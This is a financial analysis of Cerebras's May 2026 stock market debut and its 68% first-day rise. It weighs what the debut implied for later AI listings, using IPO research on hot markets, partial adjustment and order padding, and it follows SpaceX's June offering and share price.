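| Cisco | +$13.66 | +84 points |
| Nvidia | +$9.92 | +61 points |
| Boeing | about −$11.26 | about −69 points |
| The other 27 members together | about +$47.82 | about +294 points |
| Total | about +$60.14 | +370 points |

Without Cisco's jump, and with every other price unchanged, the Dow would have closed at about 49,979 instead of above 50,000. Cisco did not account for most of the Dow's gain, though, and Boeing's fall offset about four-fifths of Cisco's contribution.

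### Chips, China, oil and interest rates

Cisco's results gave investors considering Cerebras shares that morning fresh evidence that big technology companies were still spending heavily on AI data centres. Cisco's quarterly revenue rose 12% from a year earlier to $15.84 billion, according to Zacks' *Stock Market News for May 15, 2026* (2026), mainly because large cloud companies needed equipment to carry AI traffic. Cisco also forecast a better current quarter than analysts expected, and its shares had their best day in nearly 15 years.

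Nvidia's shares rose 4.4% because the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy its H200 chip. Stocktwits' *S&P500, Nasdaq At Record Highs, Dow Regains 50,000 level*, citing Reuters, described the H200 as Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. President Donald Trump was in Beijing that day to meet President Xi Jinping. The bank UBS also raised its target for Nvidia's share price from $245 to $275. Nvidia was worth almost $6 trillion, so its gain that day came to roughly $250 billion, more than three times Cerebras's closing market value.

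Other conditions were less favourable. The Iran war had closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which oil tankers leave the Persian Gulf. Brent crude, the international benchmark, settled at $105.72 a barrel, AP reported, up from about $70 before the war. Expensive oil raises inflation and leaves households with less to spend on other things.

Interest rates were also fairly high, but steady. The yield on ten-year US government bonds ended the day at 4.46% or 4.47%, depending on the report. Higher yields usually do the most harm to the share prices of companies like Cerebras, whose expected profits lie far in the future, because investors can earn more from safe bonds while they wait. A sharp rise in yields that day could therefore have hurt the debut.

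### How far the market explains the debut

The market's rise on 14 May explains almost none of Cerebras's 68% first-day gain. The Nasdaq Composite rose 0.9%, and the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, rose only 0.5% as some investors took profits from the day before.

The rise in other chipmakers' shares before the debut explains more. SiliconANGLE reported that shares in Intel, AMD and Micron had each risen by more than 80% in a month. These were among the industry's biggest winners, so they overstate the typical gain, but investors might compare them with Cerebras. When such shares rise that fast, a price range set at the beginning of May soon looks low. Even the final price, 16% above the top of the raised range, may not have kept up with the market.

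Buyers were also paying well above the offer price for new listings outside the chip industry. April's five large offerings rose an average of 36.5% on their first day, a little more than half of the Cerebras return. Five offerings are too few for a firm baseline, and conditions had changed by May, but their returns suggest that a good part of the Cerebras jump had little to do with the company or AI.

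The rest probably reflects the company's particular circumstances. Few of its shares were available, and investors had few other ways to buy shares in a business devoted almost entirely to making AI processors. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive, argued that demand for its product was real. He told Nolan and Goldman that OpenAI and Anthropic had far more customer demand than computing capacity to serve it. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Cisco's results gave his claim some support.

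These explanations are hard to separate completely, because spending on AI was also a major reason the market was at a record. Gargi Pal Chaudhuri, a strategist at the asset manager BlackRock, told AP that this was "still an AI-led market", although she thought the benefits were spreading to other industries. Hyerczyk complained that one or two sectors, such as semiconductors, were controlling the rally. Briefing.com noted that some analysts worried about speculative excess in AI shares, and only six of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose on the day.

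Investors bought Cerebras at $311.07 despite a war and expensive oil, but almost everything connected with AI hardware was rising at the time. A fall in chip shares would threaten both that price and investors' optimism.

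## What the debut was taken to show, April to May 2026

### What people hoped to see beforehand

In April, before Cerebras began its roadshow, lawyers were describing what a healthy IPO market would look like. David Peinsipp of Cooley wanted to see several successful IPOs first, but told Strom that it was "not going to take much" for waiting companies to follow. Cerebras's debut would not meet that standard alone, but it came a month after five other offerings that all rose on their first day. Michael Kaplan of Davis Polk, the firm that later advised Cerebras's underwriters, thought the IPO window would reopen when the Iran war quietened down. Both were talking about IPOs in general.

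In the week of the debut, The Information, a technology news site, asked the narrower question of how many AI chip designers the stock market could support, in an article that Parekh quoted at length in *AI*. The Information expected Cerebras to be "a big hit" if it followed the pattern of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. CoreWeave had sold shares at $40 in March 2025, and they had reached $114 even though the company was spending billions of dollars more than it took in. But The Information doubted that the comparison was conclusive, because CoreWeave benefited from a shortage of computing power. Chip buyers could already choose between Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and several were designing their own chips.

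JPMorgan wanted to see whether stock market investors would "validate private market valuations" of the major AI companies over time, according to EnterpriseAM's *Cerebras pops on first day of trading in biggest year for AI*. Cerebras passed an early version of this test when its shares first closed at 3.5 times what private investors had paid a few months before, but one day of trading could not show whether the price would last.

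### "The water's warm"

Rick Heitzmann, a partner at the venture capital firm FirstMark, gave the most optimistic interpretation. He said the debut would encourage other companies to think "jump in, the water's warm", The Next Web reported. Venture firms have an interest in saying this, because they need IPOs to turn their holdings into cash.

Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Winners & Losers* (2026), published three days after the debut, described SpaceX as "no doubt thrilled by Cerebras' trading", which was a guess. Renaissance runs a fund that holds newly listed shares, so it benefits when investors are keen on IPOs, although it was critical of Cerebras's price.

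The optimists' best evidence was that investors had bought more than one large offering. US IPOs raised about $10 billion that week, taking Renaissance's total for the year from $18 billion to $28 billion. Cerebras accounted for a little over half of the week's $10 billion. Shares in Fervo Energy, a geothermal power company, had risen by more than 50% by the end of the week, and a Blackstone trust that invests in digital infrastructure raised $1.75 billion. Axios' *Cerebras success could lead to IPO wave* (2026) suggested that the three offerings together might lead a wider group of AI-linked companies to go public after being content to raise money privately.

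Some demand also seemed to go unmet. Many investors who asked for Cerebras shares received none, and funds that received some got far fewer than they wanted, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in InvestmentNews' *Cerebras IPO explodes onto Nasdaq as AI chip frenzy mints billionaires* (2026). Some of those investors might buy the next AI offering instead, but they may also have asked for more shares than they wanted.

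Bankers were equally confident. In the Financial Times' *Wall Street prepares for boom in tech IPOs after Cerebras’ success*, Magdalena Heinrich of Bank of America said US IPOs were on pace to raise nearly $90 billion in 2026. Sales by SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would take the total well past the 2021 record of $156 billion, according to the data company Dealogic's figure for that year. Jamie Turturici of Barclays, who worked on the Cerebras offering, spoke of "the front innings of a longer cycle". He said his team had its longest list of IPO candidates in more than six years and chip industry companies were "racing to get to market".

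Barclays had just shared in the Cerebras fee and hoped to earn more from those candidates. Turturici's colleague Rob Stowe optimistically compared the mood to very strong years such as 2021, but the 2021 boom had collapsed within a year.

Any effect on SpaceX itself is harder to find. SpaceX had set its timetable by early April, so keeping to it would not show that Cerebras had encouraged the company. A higher valuation might have been better evidence, and the reported target did rise from $1.75 trillion in April to more than $2 trillion the day after the debut. But by 5 June it was back to nearly $1.8 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic IPOs Drive Work to Big Law Practices* (2026).

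### A market open only to AI

Sam Lessin, a partner at the venture firm Slow Ventures, was much less optimistic about what the debut meant for most companies. He told CNBC it was "very hard to care about anything other than the $3 trillion potential IPOs", meaning those of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. The $3 trillion is roughly the three companies' combined value. They hoped to raise a small part of that, but even the lower estimate, $150 billion, was more than five times what all US IPOs had raised so far that year.

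The Next Web made an argument similar to Lessin's, but about money rather than attention. It asked whether big funds would have enough left for business software, financial technology and consumer companies after buying into the three. It named Databricks, a data software company valued at $134 billion, along with Canva and Discord, as companies founded before ChatGPT that now had to compete with AI for investors' interest.

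Briefs' *Cerebras Just Had The Biggest U.S. Tech IPO Since Uber* (2026) relayed similar comments made to CNBC. Renos Savvides of the asset manager Neuberger Berman said nobody wanted to be caught in "the SpaceX blast radius". Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures called the market "a story of haves and have-nots". Lise Buyer, whose firm Class V Group advises companies on IPOs, said older start-ups were preparing while they waited for clearer signals. Lessin's and Das's caution deserves some extra weight because venture investors usually gain by talking up the IPO market.

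Another listing in the same week gave them some support. GMR Solutions, an emergency medical company backed by the investment firm KKR, cut its offer price, and its shares still fell more than 10% after listing. But Renaissance attributed this to the company's slow growth and heavy debt, which would have put off many investors even without an AI boom. The 2025 listings were stronger evidence. The Information noted that most technology companies that listed that year without a link to AI had fared very differently from CoreWeave.

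Bankers disputed the idea of a two-tier market. Stowe pointed to strong demand for health care, property and clean energy offerings, and Arnaud Blanchard of Morgan Stanley wrote on 27 May that the market was "much broader than just one or two themes". Renaissance Capital listed both their banks as lead underwriters of the Cerebras offering. Both banks also wanted business from companies in other industries.

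Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as an AI company. Renaissance said that three offerings of more than $1 billion that week had "an AI angle", and the two besides Cerebras were probably Fervo and the Blackstone trust. Fervo sells electricity, but investors valued it partly because data centres need so much power. If Stowe meant these two when he mentioned clean energy and property, his examples support Lessin's case more than his own. Liftoff Mobile, an advertising company, was a better counterexample. It had halted its IPO in February, then raised $437 million in early June, and its shares rose 21% on the first day.

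Lessin and The Next Web were also making two separate claims, with different implications for smaller AI companies. These companies would have no trouble listing after SpaceX if investors simply preferred AI, but they too would struggle if SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic used up the available money.

### Doubts about the price

Renaissance put Cerebras's valuation at more than 100 times forward sales, the revenue analysts expect over roughly the next year. It thought "priced to perfection" was a fair description, meaning that the price left no room for disappointment. The shares fell about 10% on their second day. Nicholas Smith, a senior analyst at Renaissance, called the valuation "quite high even out to 2028", according to PixelMind AI.

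That multiple depends heavily on which year's sales are used. If Renaissance used the fully diluted value of $95 billion, it was assuming sales of less than $950 million. Cerebras expected its backlog alone to bring in an average of $1.85 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, and $95 billion is about 51 times that average. This was still expensive compared with Nvidia, which was already highly profitable and traded at about 27 times its past sales, according to Parameter.

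Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, went further and estimated a fair value of about $115 a share, or roughly $25 billion for the company. That was 63% below the first day's close and 38% below the offer price. Luria based his estimate mainly on the backlog, which was almost the same amount. He was therefore valuing each dollar of contracted revenue at about a dollar, before the costs of earning it, and allowing very little for customers Cerebras had yet to win.

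Luria's technical objection was that Cerebras sold a niche product. He said the chip's size had so far limited its use to smaller, simpler models, and the company had not yet shown it could manufacture the chip reliably in large numbers. The system might be faster for some tasks, but it "lacks the versatility of existing AI compute infrastructure". Andrew Feldman, the chief executive, told Barron's that private customers were already running larger models and that Cerebras would demonstrate this publicly within weeks.

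Defenders of the price argued that the market for fast AI would be enormous. Futurum Group's *Cerebras’ $95B First Day Valuation Sizes Up the 2028 XPU Opportunity* treated the valuation as a bet on growing demand for specialised AI processors ("XPUs"), and interpreted the second-day fall as doubt about how soon that demand would arrive. Garfinkle (2026), in *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO*, quoted Feldman's rough calculation that if each of the world's 47 million software engineers used $100,000 of AI output a year, the total would be nearly $5 trillion.

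Feldman's calculation is a weak defence of the price. Many engineers earn less than $100,000, and most of the $5 trillion would go to AI developers, cloud companies and other chipmakers. He also had a great deal at stake, with shares and options that Forbes estimated were worth about $3.4 billion.

Eric Vishria of Benchmark, an early investor in Cerebras, expected no large market for slow AI, because he could think of none for slow internet, search or streaming. Benchmark had invested $268 million in Cerebras, and its stake was worth $5.5 billion at the end of the first day of trading. Karl Alomar of M13, a venture firm with no stake in the company, accepted that there was demand but wanted proof that Cerebras could manufacture in volume, deliver on time and serve several big customers at once.

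If Cerebras was overpriced, the implications for OpenAI and Anthropic depended on the reason. Luria's objections were specific to Cerebras's chip, so if he was right, its shares could fall a long way without making an AI developer any less attractive. Renaissance made a broader complaint, describing Cerebras, Fervo and several other recent or planned listings as "lottery tickets" and saying that so many had rarely received such large valuations. If investors were overpaying for ambitious companies in general, the three larger offerings were exposed to the same correction.

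Axios wrote that trouble could also spread through individual investors, who might avoid the next big AI offering if they lost money in a sharp fall in Cerebras shares. This risk mattered most to SpaceX, which wanted small investors to buy an unusually large part of its offering four weeks later. Axios and Garfinkle both gave the example of Figma, a design software company that listed in 2025 to similar excitement and had since lost more than 80% of its value. Garfinkle expected Cerebras either to soar or to fall as Figma had within a year. Axios thought the first real test would come when insiders began to sell, which the company's staggered lock-up allowed unusually early.

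### Listing before the giants

Smith also explained the timing to Morningstar, saying that the AI market "can turn on a dime" and that Cerebras was "getting out while the going is good", before bigger names could overshadow it. AllMind AI's *Cerebras Leads Crop of IPOs Rushing to Tap Market Before SpaceX*, a summary of news from the start of the roadshow, described a group of companies trying to do the same.

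If Smith was right, the debut was an easier test than it looked. Cerebras sold its shares when investors who wanted to own an AI company had few alternatives on the stock market. Its success could not show how investors would behave once they could also buy shares in SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those three companies might even have helped Cerebras by giving it a reason to list while shares in AI companies were still scarce.

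The dates are consistent with this. Cerebras began its roadshow almost as soon as the rules allowed and finished four weeks before SpaceX's expected listing. But Cerebras had other reasons to move quickly. The April ceasefire had calmed the market, chip shares were rising sharply, and the company needed money to build capacity for OpenAI. Renaissance expected few IPOs in the second half of May, while companies filed their first-quarter accounts, so a company that missed the middle of the month risked marketing its shares at the same time as SpaceX.

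The queue of later AI share offerings may explain why Cerebras chose to list in May rather than the autumn, but not why it wanted to list at all, since the company had first filed in 2024.

### What the lawyers expected

By early June, capital markets lawyers were busier and more optimistic than in April. Ian Schuman of Latham & Watkins, which had advised Cerebras, told Bloomberg Government that the market was "definitely open" and that he expected companies to bring their plans forward. Thomas Ivey of Skadden said his firm was working with many large clients preparing to list, in industries from mining to health care. Law firms earn fees for this work whether or not the shares do well afterwards.

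Most of what they said about large offerings was about those still to come. Schuman predicted that a good showing by "some of these larger deals, especially marquee names" would speed up other listings. Ryan Dzierniejko, who leads Skadden's capital markets practice, was more careful. He said large, high-profile offerings can encourage others, but can also make the market more cautious "if pricing or aftermarket performance disappoints". He was discussing SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, and did not assess Cerebras.

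Companies deciding whether to list in the autumn would know how Cerebras shares had performed over several months, and a long fall could undo the encouragement they took from the first day. An offering as large as SpaceX's could encourage or discourage them much more, and would soon make the Cerebras debut outdated as a guide.

### How later events could settle the argument

These interpretations partly overlap, and Smith held two of them at once. They do differ in what they imply about the following months.

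| Interpretation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The market was open to companies generally | Companies in many industries list, and their shares stay above the offer price | Companies postpone, or most new shares soon fall below the offer price |
| It was open only to AI companies | Companies without a link to AI delay or accept low prices, while AI companies list easily | Several software or consumer companies list successfully |
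| The three giants would absorb the available money | Smaller companies, including those in AI, struggle during and after the giants' sales | Smaller companies raise money easily in the same weeks |
| Cerebras's price was excessive | The shares fall far below $311 even though the company delivers on time and other chip shares hold up | Sales grow fast enough to sustain the price after insiders can sell |
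| Cerebras listed early to avoid the giants | Similar companies also list before SpaceX or wait until well after it | Similar companies list alongside the giants and do just as well |

A successful SpaceX offering would not show whether the market was open to all companies or only to AI companies, because both Heitzmann and Lessin would have expected it. Listings by companies such as Canva would be more informative. A fall in Cerebras shares would not by itself show that the original price had been unreasonable, since late deliveries to OpenAI or a slump in all chip shares could also cause one.

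At about the time of the debut, EnterpriseAM reported that analysts gave Anthropic an even chance of listing in 2026 and OpenAI a one-in-three chance. An Anthropic IPO that year would therefore be only weak evidence that Cerebras's debut had any effect, and those analysts already thought a delay at OpenAI was more likely than not.

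## How much one offering can reveal about the next

Heitzmann, Lessin and the others were generalising from one company's first days of trading. Finance researchers have studied the same question using data on thousands of IPOs. Their results give some support to the optimists, but also suggest that most people were looking at the wrong number.

### Clusters of high first-day returns

Roger Ibbotson and Jeffrey Jaffe described "hot issue" markets in 1975, using US offerings from 1960 to 1970. In some months most new shares jumped on their first day, and these months tended to follow one another. In *IPO Market Cycles* (2002), Lowry and Schwert confirmed the pattern and found that more companies go public after a run of high first-day returns.

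The link between first-day returns in different months weakens as the gap between them grows. From 1960 to 1997, according to Lowry and Schwert, the correlation between one month's average first-day return and the next month's was 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Over a gap of five months it was 0.28. From 1985 to 1997 the correlations were weaker, at 0.30 after one month and 0.04 after five. On this evidence, the Cerebras debut was a better guide to SpaceX's offering in June than to any offering OpenAI or Anthropic might make in the autumn. Even for June it was a rough guide, because these correlations are between averages of many offerings, not between individual ones.

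In the 1985 to 1997 data, 32 companies usually went public each month. When the average first-day return rose by 10 percentage points, about 4.5 more did so the following month. Heitzmann's prediction that other companies would go public too therefore had some precedent.

Companies rush to list just when others are selling their shares too cheaply. Lowry and Schwert's explanation for this seemingly odd timing is that high first-day returns follow news that investors value young companies more highly than the banks had assumed. They also found that a company filing in a hot month could not expect its shares to be more underpriced as a result.

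### What the offer price had already revealed

Much of a first-day return is predictable the evening before trading begins. *The underpricing of initial public offerings and the partial adjustment phenomenon* (Hanley, 1993) compared the final offer prices of 1,430 US offerings from 1983 to 1987 with the price ranges in their preliminary prospectuses. Ritter has repeated the comparison with recent offerings.

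| Final offer price | Average first-day return, 1983–87 (Hanley) | Average first-day return, 2020–25 (Ritter) |
|---|---|---|
| Below the first range | 0.6% | 6% |
| Within the range | 10.0% | 21% |
| Above the range | 20.7% | 51% |

When demand is strong, banks raise the offer price, but not enough to eliminate the first-day gain. Researchers call this partial adjustment. Hanley explains it with a model by Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt. In their model, big investors have a reason to hide what they would pay for the shares, because a lower offer price means a larger profit. To get honest answers, the bank has to leave some profit for investors who reveal strong interest. Hanley's example is Microsoft's 1986 IPO, where the first price range was $16 to $19, the offer price was $21, and the shares closed their first day at $27.75, up 32%.

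Cerebras followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Its offer price was 54% above the middle of its first range, compared with an average of 21% for Hanley's above-range group. Lowry and Schwert, using 3,832 offerings, estimated that each 10% increase over the middle of the range went with a first-day return about 9 points higher. By that estimate, Cerebras's return would be 48 points higher than if it had priced at the middle. This applies their equation well beyond ordinary cases, and the equation explains only 22% of the variation in first-day returns between companies. Still, the $185 price on 13 May gave investors good reason to expect a big jump the next day. The 68% return was 17 points above the recent average for offerings priced above their range.

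Lowry and Schwert then tested which information other companies act on. They split first-day returns into a part that was predictable once the offer price was known and a surprise that came only with trading. New filings rose after the predictable part was high, but had no reliable relationship with the surprise (p = 0.574, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong more than half the time). The relationship between the surprise and the number of completed IPOs was borderline (p = 0.063).

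If AI companies behave like the companies in that sample, the rise from $115 to $185 during the roadshow mattered more to them than the jump to $311 that made the headlines. But by Ritter's figures, offerings in those years raised only about $52 million on average, roughly a hundredth of what Cerebras raised. The study also counts the companies that file, and a company can file and still fail to sell its shares.

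### What a first-day return mixes together

Strong demand for a company raises its first-day return, but so do a cautious offer price, a small float and a rising market. The closing price alone is not enough to work out how much each contributed.

Suppose that Cerebras shares had some lasting value, V, the price at which they would trade once insiders could sell and the excitement had passed. The first-day return then has two parts:

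closing price ÷ offer price = (V ÷ offer price) × (closing price ÷ V)

If a share was worth $250, that was 35% more than the offer price, and buyers at the close paid 24% too much. If it was worth $115, as Gil Luria estimated, the offer price was 61% too high and the closing price was 2.7 times its value. The first-day return is 68% in both cases, although the first would encourage OpenAI and Anthropic and the second would be a warning to them.

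Cerebras's small float probably enlarged the second part, and the rise in chip shares before the debut may have enlarged both.

The dot-com boom shows that a large first-day rise can mean little. The average first-day return in 1999 was 71%, according to Ritter, so Cerebras would have been slightly below average that year. The companies that listed in 1999 returned -48% over the next three years, Fortune (2026) reported from Ritter's data. IPOs whose shares at least double on the first day are concentrated in booms. Ritter's tables show 193 among the 856 IPOs in 1999 and 2000, but only 79 among the 2,824 from 2001 to 2025, and half of those 79 came in 2020 and 2021.

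Two debuts from 2025 were poor guides to how the shares later performed. CoreWeave priced its shares at $40, below its planned range, and they ended their first day no higher, but they had nearly tripled by the time Cerebras listed. Figma sold shares at $33 in July, and they closed their first day at $115.50, up 250%. They later fell by more than 80%, which, if measured from that close, would put them at about $23 or less, well below the offer price. Eric Vishria of Benchmark compared an IPO to draft day in professional sports, telling Morningstar that a good one was "not necessarily indicative of a good career".

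CoreWeave and Figma show that a stock's first day of trading can be misleading, but they are extreme cases, so they don't show how often this happens. In a larger sample, Hanley found that neither the first-day return nor the change in the offer price explained how shares performed in the long run.

Investors who buy IPO shares on the first day have usually done worse than the market. Ritter followed 9,181 IPOs from 1980 to 2023 and found that they returned 19.4% on average in the three years after the first day's close, 20.2 points less than the market. Most of the shortfall came from very small companies. Companies with annual sales above $100 million, as Cerebras had, trailed the market by only 2.8 points. Investors who received shares at the offer price did much better. Measured from that price, technology IPOs outside the 1999 and 2000 boom beat the market by 25.8 points over three years.

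### Why investors inflate their orders

Many people also cited Cerebras's large order book as evidence of demand, but investors who expect to receive only part of their order ask for more shares than they want. This padding can grow from one offering to the next even if demand does not. Suppose investors always want twice as many shares as are on sale. In the first offering they order what they want, and each receives half. In the second they expect to receive half of any order, so they ask for double. The book is then four times the shares on sale, and each investor receives a quarter of the order. If they keep adjusting this way, the book reaches 16 times the shares on sale by the fourth offering.

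Padding is limited because an investor who asks for too many shares may receive all of them if others drop out, and because banks have some idea of how much their regular clients can afford. In Benveniste and Spindt's model, investors also have a reason to understate the price they would pay. An order book can therefore overstate how many shares investors want without showing how much they would pay for each one.

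The source of Morningstar's figure of 20 times also matters. It came from David Yakobovitch, whose firm, DataPower Capital, had invested in Cerebras a few months earlier. The offer price is better evidence than the order book, because investors actually paid $185 a share.

### How far a 68% rise should change a forecast

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief after new evidence, can combine these points. The probabilities in this example are illustrative.

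Before the debut, an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that demand for AI shares is strong and will last. The alternative is that demand is weak underneath and the market is merely excited. The observer also thinks that a company like Cerebras would rise by 68% or more in 40% of cases if demand is strong, and in 20% of cases if the market is merely excited. After seeing such a rise, the observer should put the chance of strong demand at:

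(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 67%

The answer depends heavily on how often excited but weak markets produce the same rise.

| Chance of such a rise if demand is weak | Chance of strong demand after seeing it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 89% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 40% | 50% |

People who treated the debut as near-proof of strong demand were implicitly assuming something like the first row. The record of 1999 and 2000 makes that assumption hard to defend.

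An observer who had already taken the offer price into account should change their estimate even less after a big first-day rise. If, say, the $185 price had raised the chance of strong demand to 67%, a big rise was likely anyway, with perhaps a 50% chance if demand was strong and 40% if it was weak. Seeing the rise would then lift the estimate of strong demand only to 71%.

OpenAI could also fail to sell its shares in a strong market, or succeed in a weak one. For example, its chance of success might be 80% with strong demand and 50% with weak demand. If Cerebras's debut raised the estimated probability of strong demand from 50% to 67%, OpenAI's overall chance of success would rise by only five percentage points, from 65% to 70%.

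### Similar companies and rivals

*Evidence of Information Spillovers in the Production of Investment Banking Services* (Benveniste, Ljungqvist and colleagues, 2003) found that companies take account of other current offerings when they set the terms of their own and decide whether to go ahead. Across the whole market, first-day returns are higher when there are more IPOs, but among similar companies listing at about the same time, they are lower when there are more offerings.

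One theory is that investors need to be paid, through cheap shares, for working out how to value a new kind of company. Banks spread that cost across the similar companies going public so the first does not bear all of it. If AI companies fit this pattern, a smaller first-day rise at a later offering would not necessarily mean that demand was fading.

A successful listing can also harm others in the industry. Hsu, Reed and Rocholl reported in 2010 that established companies performed worse after a competitor's IPO. The competitor's new money may have caused the decline, although a change affecting the whole industry could have caused both the decline and the IPO. *Does an Industry Effect Exist for Initial Public Offerings?* found no significant effect on rivals' values on average, because the effects of good news about the industry and stronger competition cancelled out. The overall effect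 was positive for the first IPO in an industry after a quiet period, and negative for technology companies and for larger IPOs in competitive industries.

Competition of this kind matters little between Cerebras and OpenAI, since Cerebras supplies OpenAI. It could matter a great deal between OpenAI and Anthropic, because whichever listed first could use the money it raised to take customers from the other. A successful offering by one would therefore be mixed news for the other.

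### Size and business

The three offerings were expected to raise more than $150 billion together, about 27 times the size of Cerebras's offering. Adding up the separate reports on each company gives a total 35 times the size. By Ritter's count, which leaves out some kinds of offering, US IPOs raised $1.19 trillion from 1980 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation. The three companies hoped to raise at least an eighth of that amount within about a year.

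| Company | Hoped-for sum compared with Cerebras's $5.55 billion | Earliest expected listing | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 13.5 times | June 2026 | Rockets and satellites, with AI a small part of revenue |
| OpenAI | about 11 times or more | Fourth quarter of 2026 | AI models |
| Anthropic | about 11 times or more | October 2026 | AI models |

Art Hogan, chief market strategist at B. Riley Wealth, warned in ION Analytics' *The AI IPO derby is off to the races* that fund managers might have to sell other holdings to buy into offerings this large. An unnamed adviser in the same article disagreed, expecting the prospect of very high returns to attract the money. Cerebras's offering was too small to show who was right. If investors ordered ten times what they wanted, their $111 billion of orders represented about $11 billion of real demand, which was twice what Cerebras was selling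 but only 7% of $150 billion.

Large companies also tend to have smaller first-day gains. In Ritter's data from 1980 to 2023, companies with at least $1 billion in sales rose 9.6% on average, compared with 19.9% for smaller ones. A 10% rise at SpaceX would be ordinary for a company of its size, even if it looked disappointing next to Cerebras's 68%.

The difference in business matters as much as the difference in size. Cerebras sells computing power, which OpenAI and Anthropic have to buy. A shortage lets Cerebras charge more and raises the other two companies' costs, so the same news could raise Cerebras's value and lower theirs. All three companies depend on continued demand for AI.

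SpaceX was a poor comparison for a different reason. Investors had trouble adding up the value of its rockets, satellites, defence contracts and AI business, one adviser told ION Analytics. Wall Street therefore increasingly expected OpenAI or Anthropic to set the standard for valuing AI developers. A banker compared this to the early social media IPOs, when the first success determined which measures investors used to judge later companies.

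## SpaceX's offering and its effect on smaller issuers, from May 2026

SpaceX began trading on 12 June 2026, 29 days after Cerebras, and raised 13.5 times as much. Its offering can be used to check two claims made in May. If the Cerebras debut encouraged the larger companies waiting to list, SpaceX's plans should have become more ambitious after 14 May. Smaller companies should have had trouble selling shares that summer if giant offerings use up investors' money, as The Next Web feared.

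### From confidential filing to a fixed price

SpaceX submitted a draft prospectus confidentially on 1 April and published it on 20 May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The company lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, and another $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its AI division made an operating loss of $2.47 billion that quarter, according to ION Analytics' *Investors rush for shares as SpaceX accelerates IPO timing*. The whole company's operating loss was $1.94 billion, so its other businesses made a combined operating profit of about half a billion dollars.

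The roadshow started on 4 June, 15 days after publication, the legal minimum. Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Roadshow Launches at Fixed Price* (2026) reported that SpaceX broke with convention by offering its shares at a fixed price of $135 instead of a range. Cerebras and its banks had raised their price as orders came in. SpaceX gave up that option, and outsiders lost an early sign of demand. That sign is useful because, as Lowry and Schwert found, other companies respond to how far an offer price rises during the roadshow.

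Before its roadshow, SpaceX lowered its target valuation from more than $2 trillion to $1.8 trillion after consulting investors in late May, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s $75 billion IPO is well oversubscribed as order books close*. A person familiar with the preparations told ION Analytics that some potential buyers were wary because they "couldn't make the math work". Analysts at the research firm Morningstar valued the company at $780 billion, less than half its target.

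SpaceX confirmed the price of $135 a share on 11 June, which valued the company at $1.77 trillion, according to Reuters (2026). News reports then put the money raised at either $75 billion, for the 555.6 million shares in the main offering, or $86 billion, which includes the 83.3 million shares (another 15%) that the banks bought under their over-allotment option. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives gross proceeds of about $85.7 billion from all 638.9 million shares. At $135 each, those shares come to $86.25 billion, and the difference of about half a billion dollars may be the banks' fee.

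Reported totals for Saudi Aramco's 2019 offering, the previous record, also differ because $25.6 billion excludes the over-allotment and $29.4 billion includes it. Renaissance Capital's *SpaceX prices record-setting $75 billion IPO at $135, as expected* (2026) compares the two companies' totals without over-allotments, and Legal Business' *Will a flurry of mega-listings spark capital markets lift-off?* compares the totals with them. SpaceX raised 2.9 times as much as Aramco by either measure. It also raised more than all US IPOs of 2024 and 2025 combined.

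### Orders for $350 billion

Investors ordered more than $350 billion of SpaceX shares, about 4.7 times the amount on sale, according to Lipschultz in *SpaceX shares close 19% higher after historic US$75 billion IPO*. Press reports gave a higher ratio for Cerebras, 20 or 25 times, but SpaceX's orders were worth more than three times as much.

Investors may also have padded their SpaceX orders less. An agent who had arranged private sales of SpaceX shares told ION Analytics that a fund that ordered too much in such a large offering might receive more shares than it wanted. Some padding was still likely. A strategist at a wealth management firm pointed to Facebook's 2012 IPO, where heavy oversubscription hid how fragile real demand was.

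SpaceX had planned to reserve up to 30% of the offering, or more than $20 billion of shares, for individual investors. It sold to them through five brokers, including Fidelity, which cut its minimum account size for the offering from $500,000 to $2,000, Fortune (2026) reported. By 11 June, SpaceX planned to reserve at least 20%, according to *SpaceX's IPO has pulled in more than $70 billion* (Cabili, 2026). Individuals ordered more than $100 billion of shares and received about $15 billion, or 20% of the main offering. They got about 15 cents of stock for each dollar they ordered, while institutions got about 24 cents on average. Nearly a third of the firms that placed orders received nothing.

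SpaceX's shares opened at $150, rose as much as 31% above the offer price and closed at $160.95. The first-day return of 19% was about twice the average in Ritter's data for companies with at least $1 billion in sales. The shares sold in the offering were worth $14.4 billion more at the closing price than at the offer price, a difference more than two and a half times what Cerebras had raised in total.

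Two investors drew opposite lessons from one day's trading in less than 5% of the company. Robert Gruendyke, a fund manager at Allspring Global Investments, said the result "bodes well for the market" and for the other large IPOs to come. Jim Chanos, known for betting against overpriced shares, said investors had historically been wise to take fewer risks after share sales this large relative to the market.

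### SpaceX shares after the first day

The shares peaked on their third day of trading and were well below the offer price by the end of July.

| Date | Share price | Compared with the $135 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, close | $160.95 | +19% |
| 16 June, high | $225.64 | +67% |
| 31 July, close | $108.37 | −20% |
| 3 August, low | $104.83 | −22% |
| 4 August, close | $125.33 | −7% |
| 6 August, close | $114.92 | −15% |
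| 12 August | $139.05 | +3% |

The small float probably contributed to both the rise and the fall. Axios' *SpaceX jumps despite big stock unlock* (2026) said that the limited supply likely supported the price at first. But investors knew when more shares would become available. The lock-up let most insiders sell up to 20% of their holdings after the second-quarter results, and more in batches through the autumn, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Is Up 49% Since Its IPO* (2026). They could sell another 10% only if the shares were at least 30% above the offer price, or $175.50, before those results, but the price was well below that.

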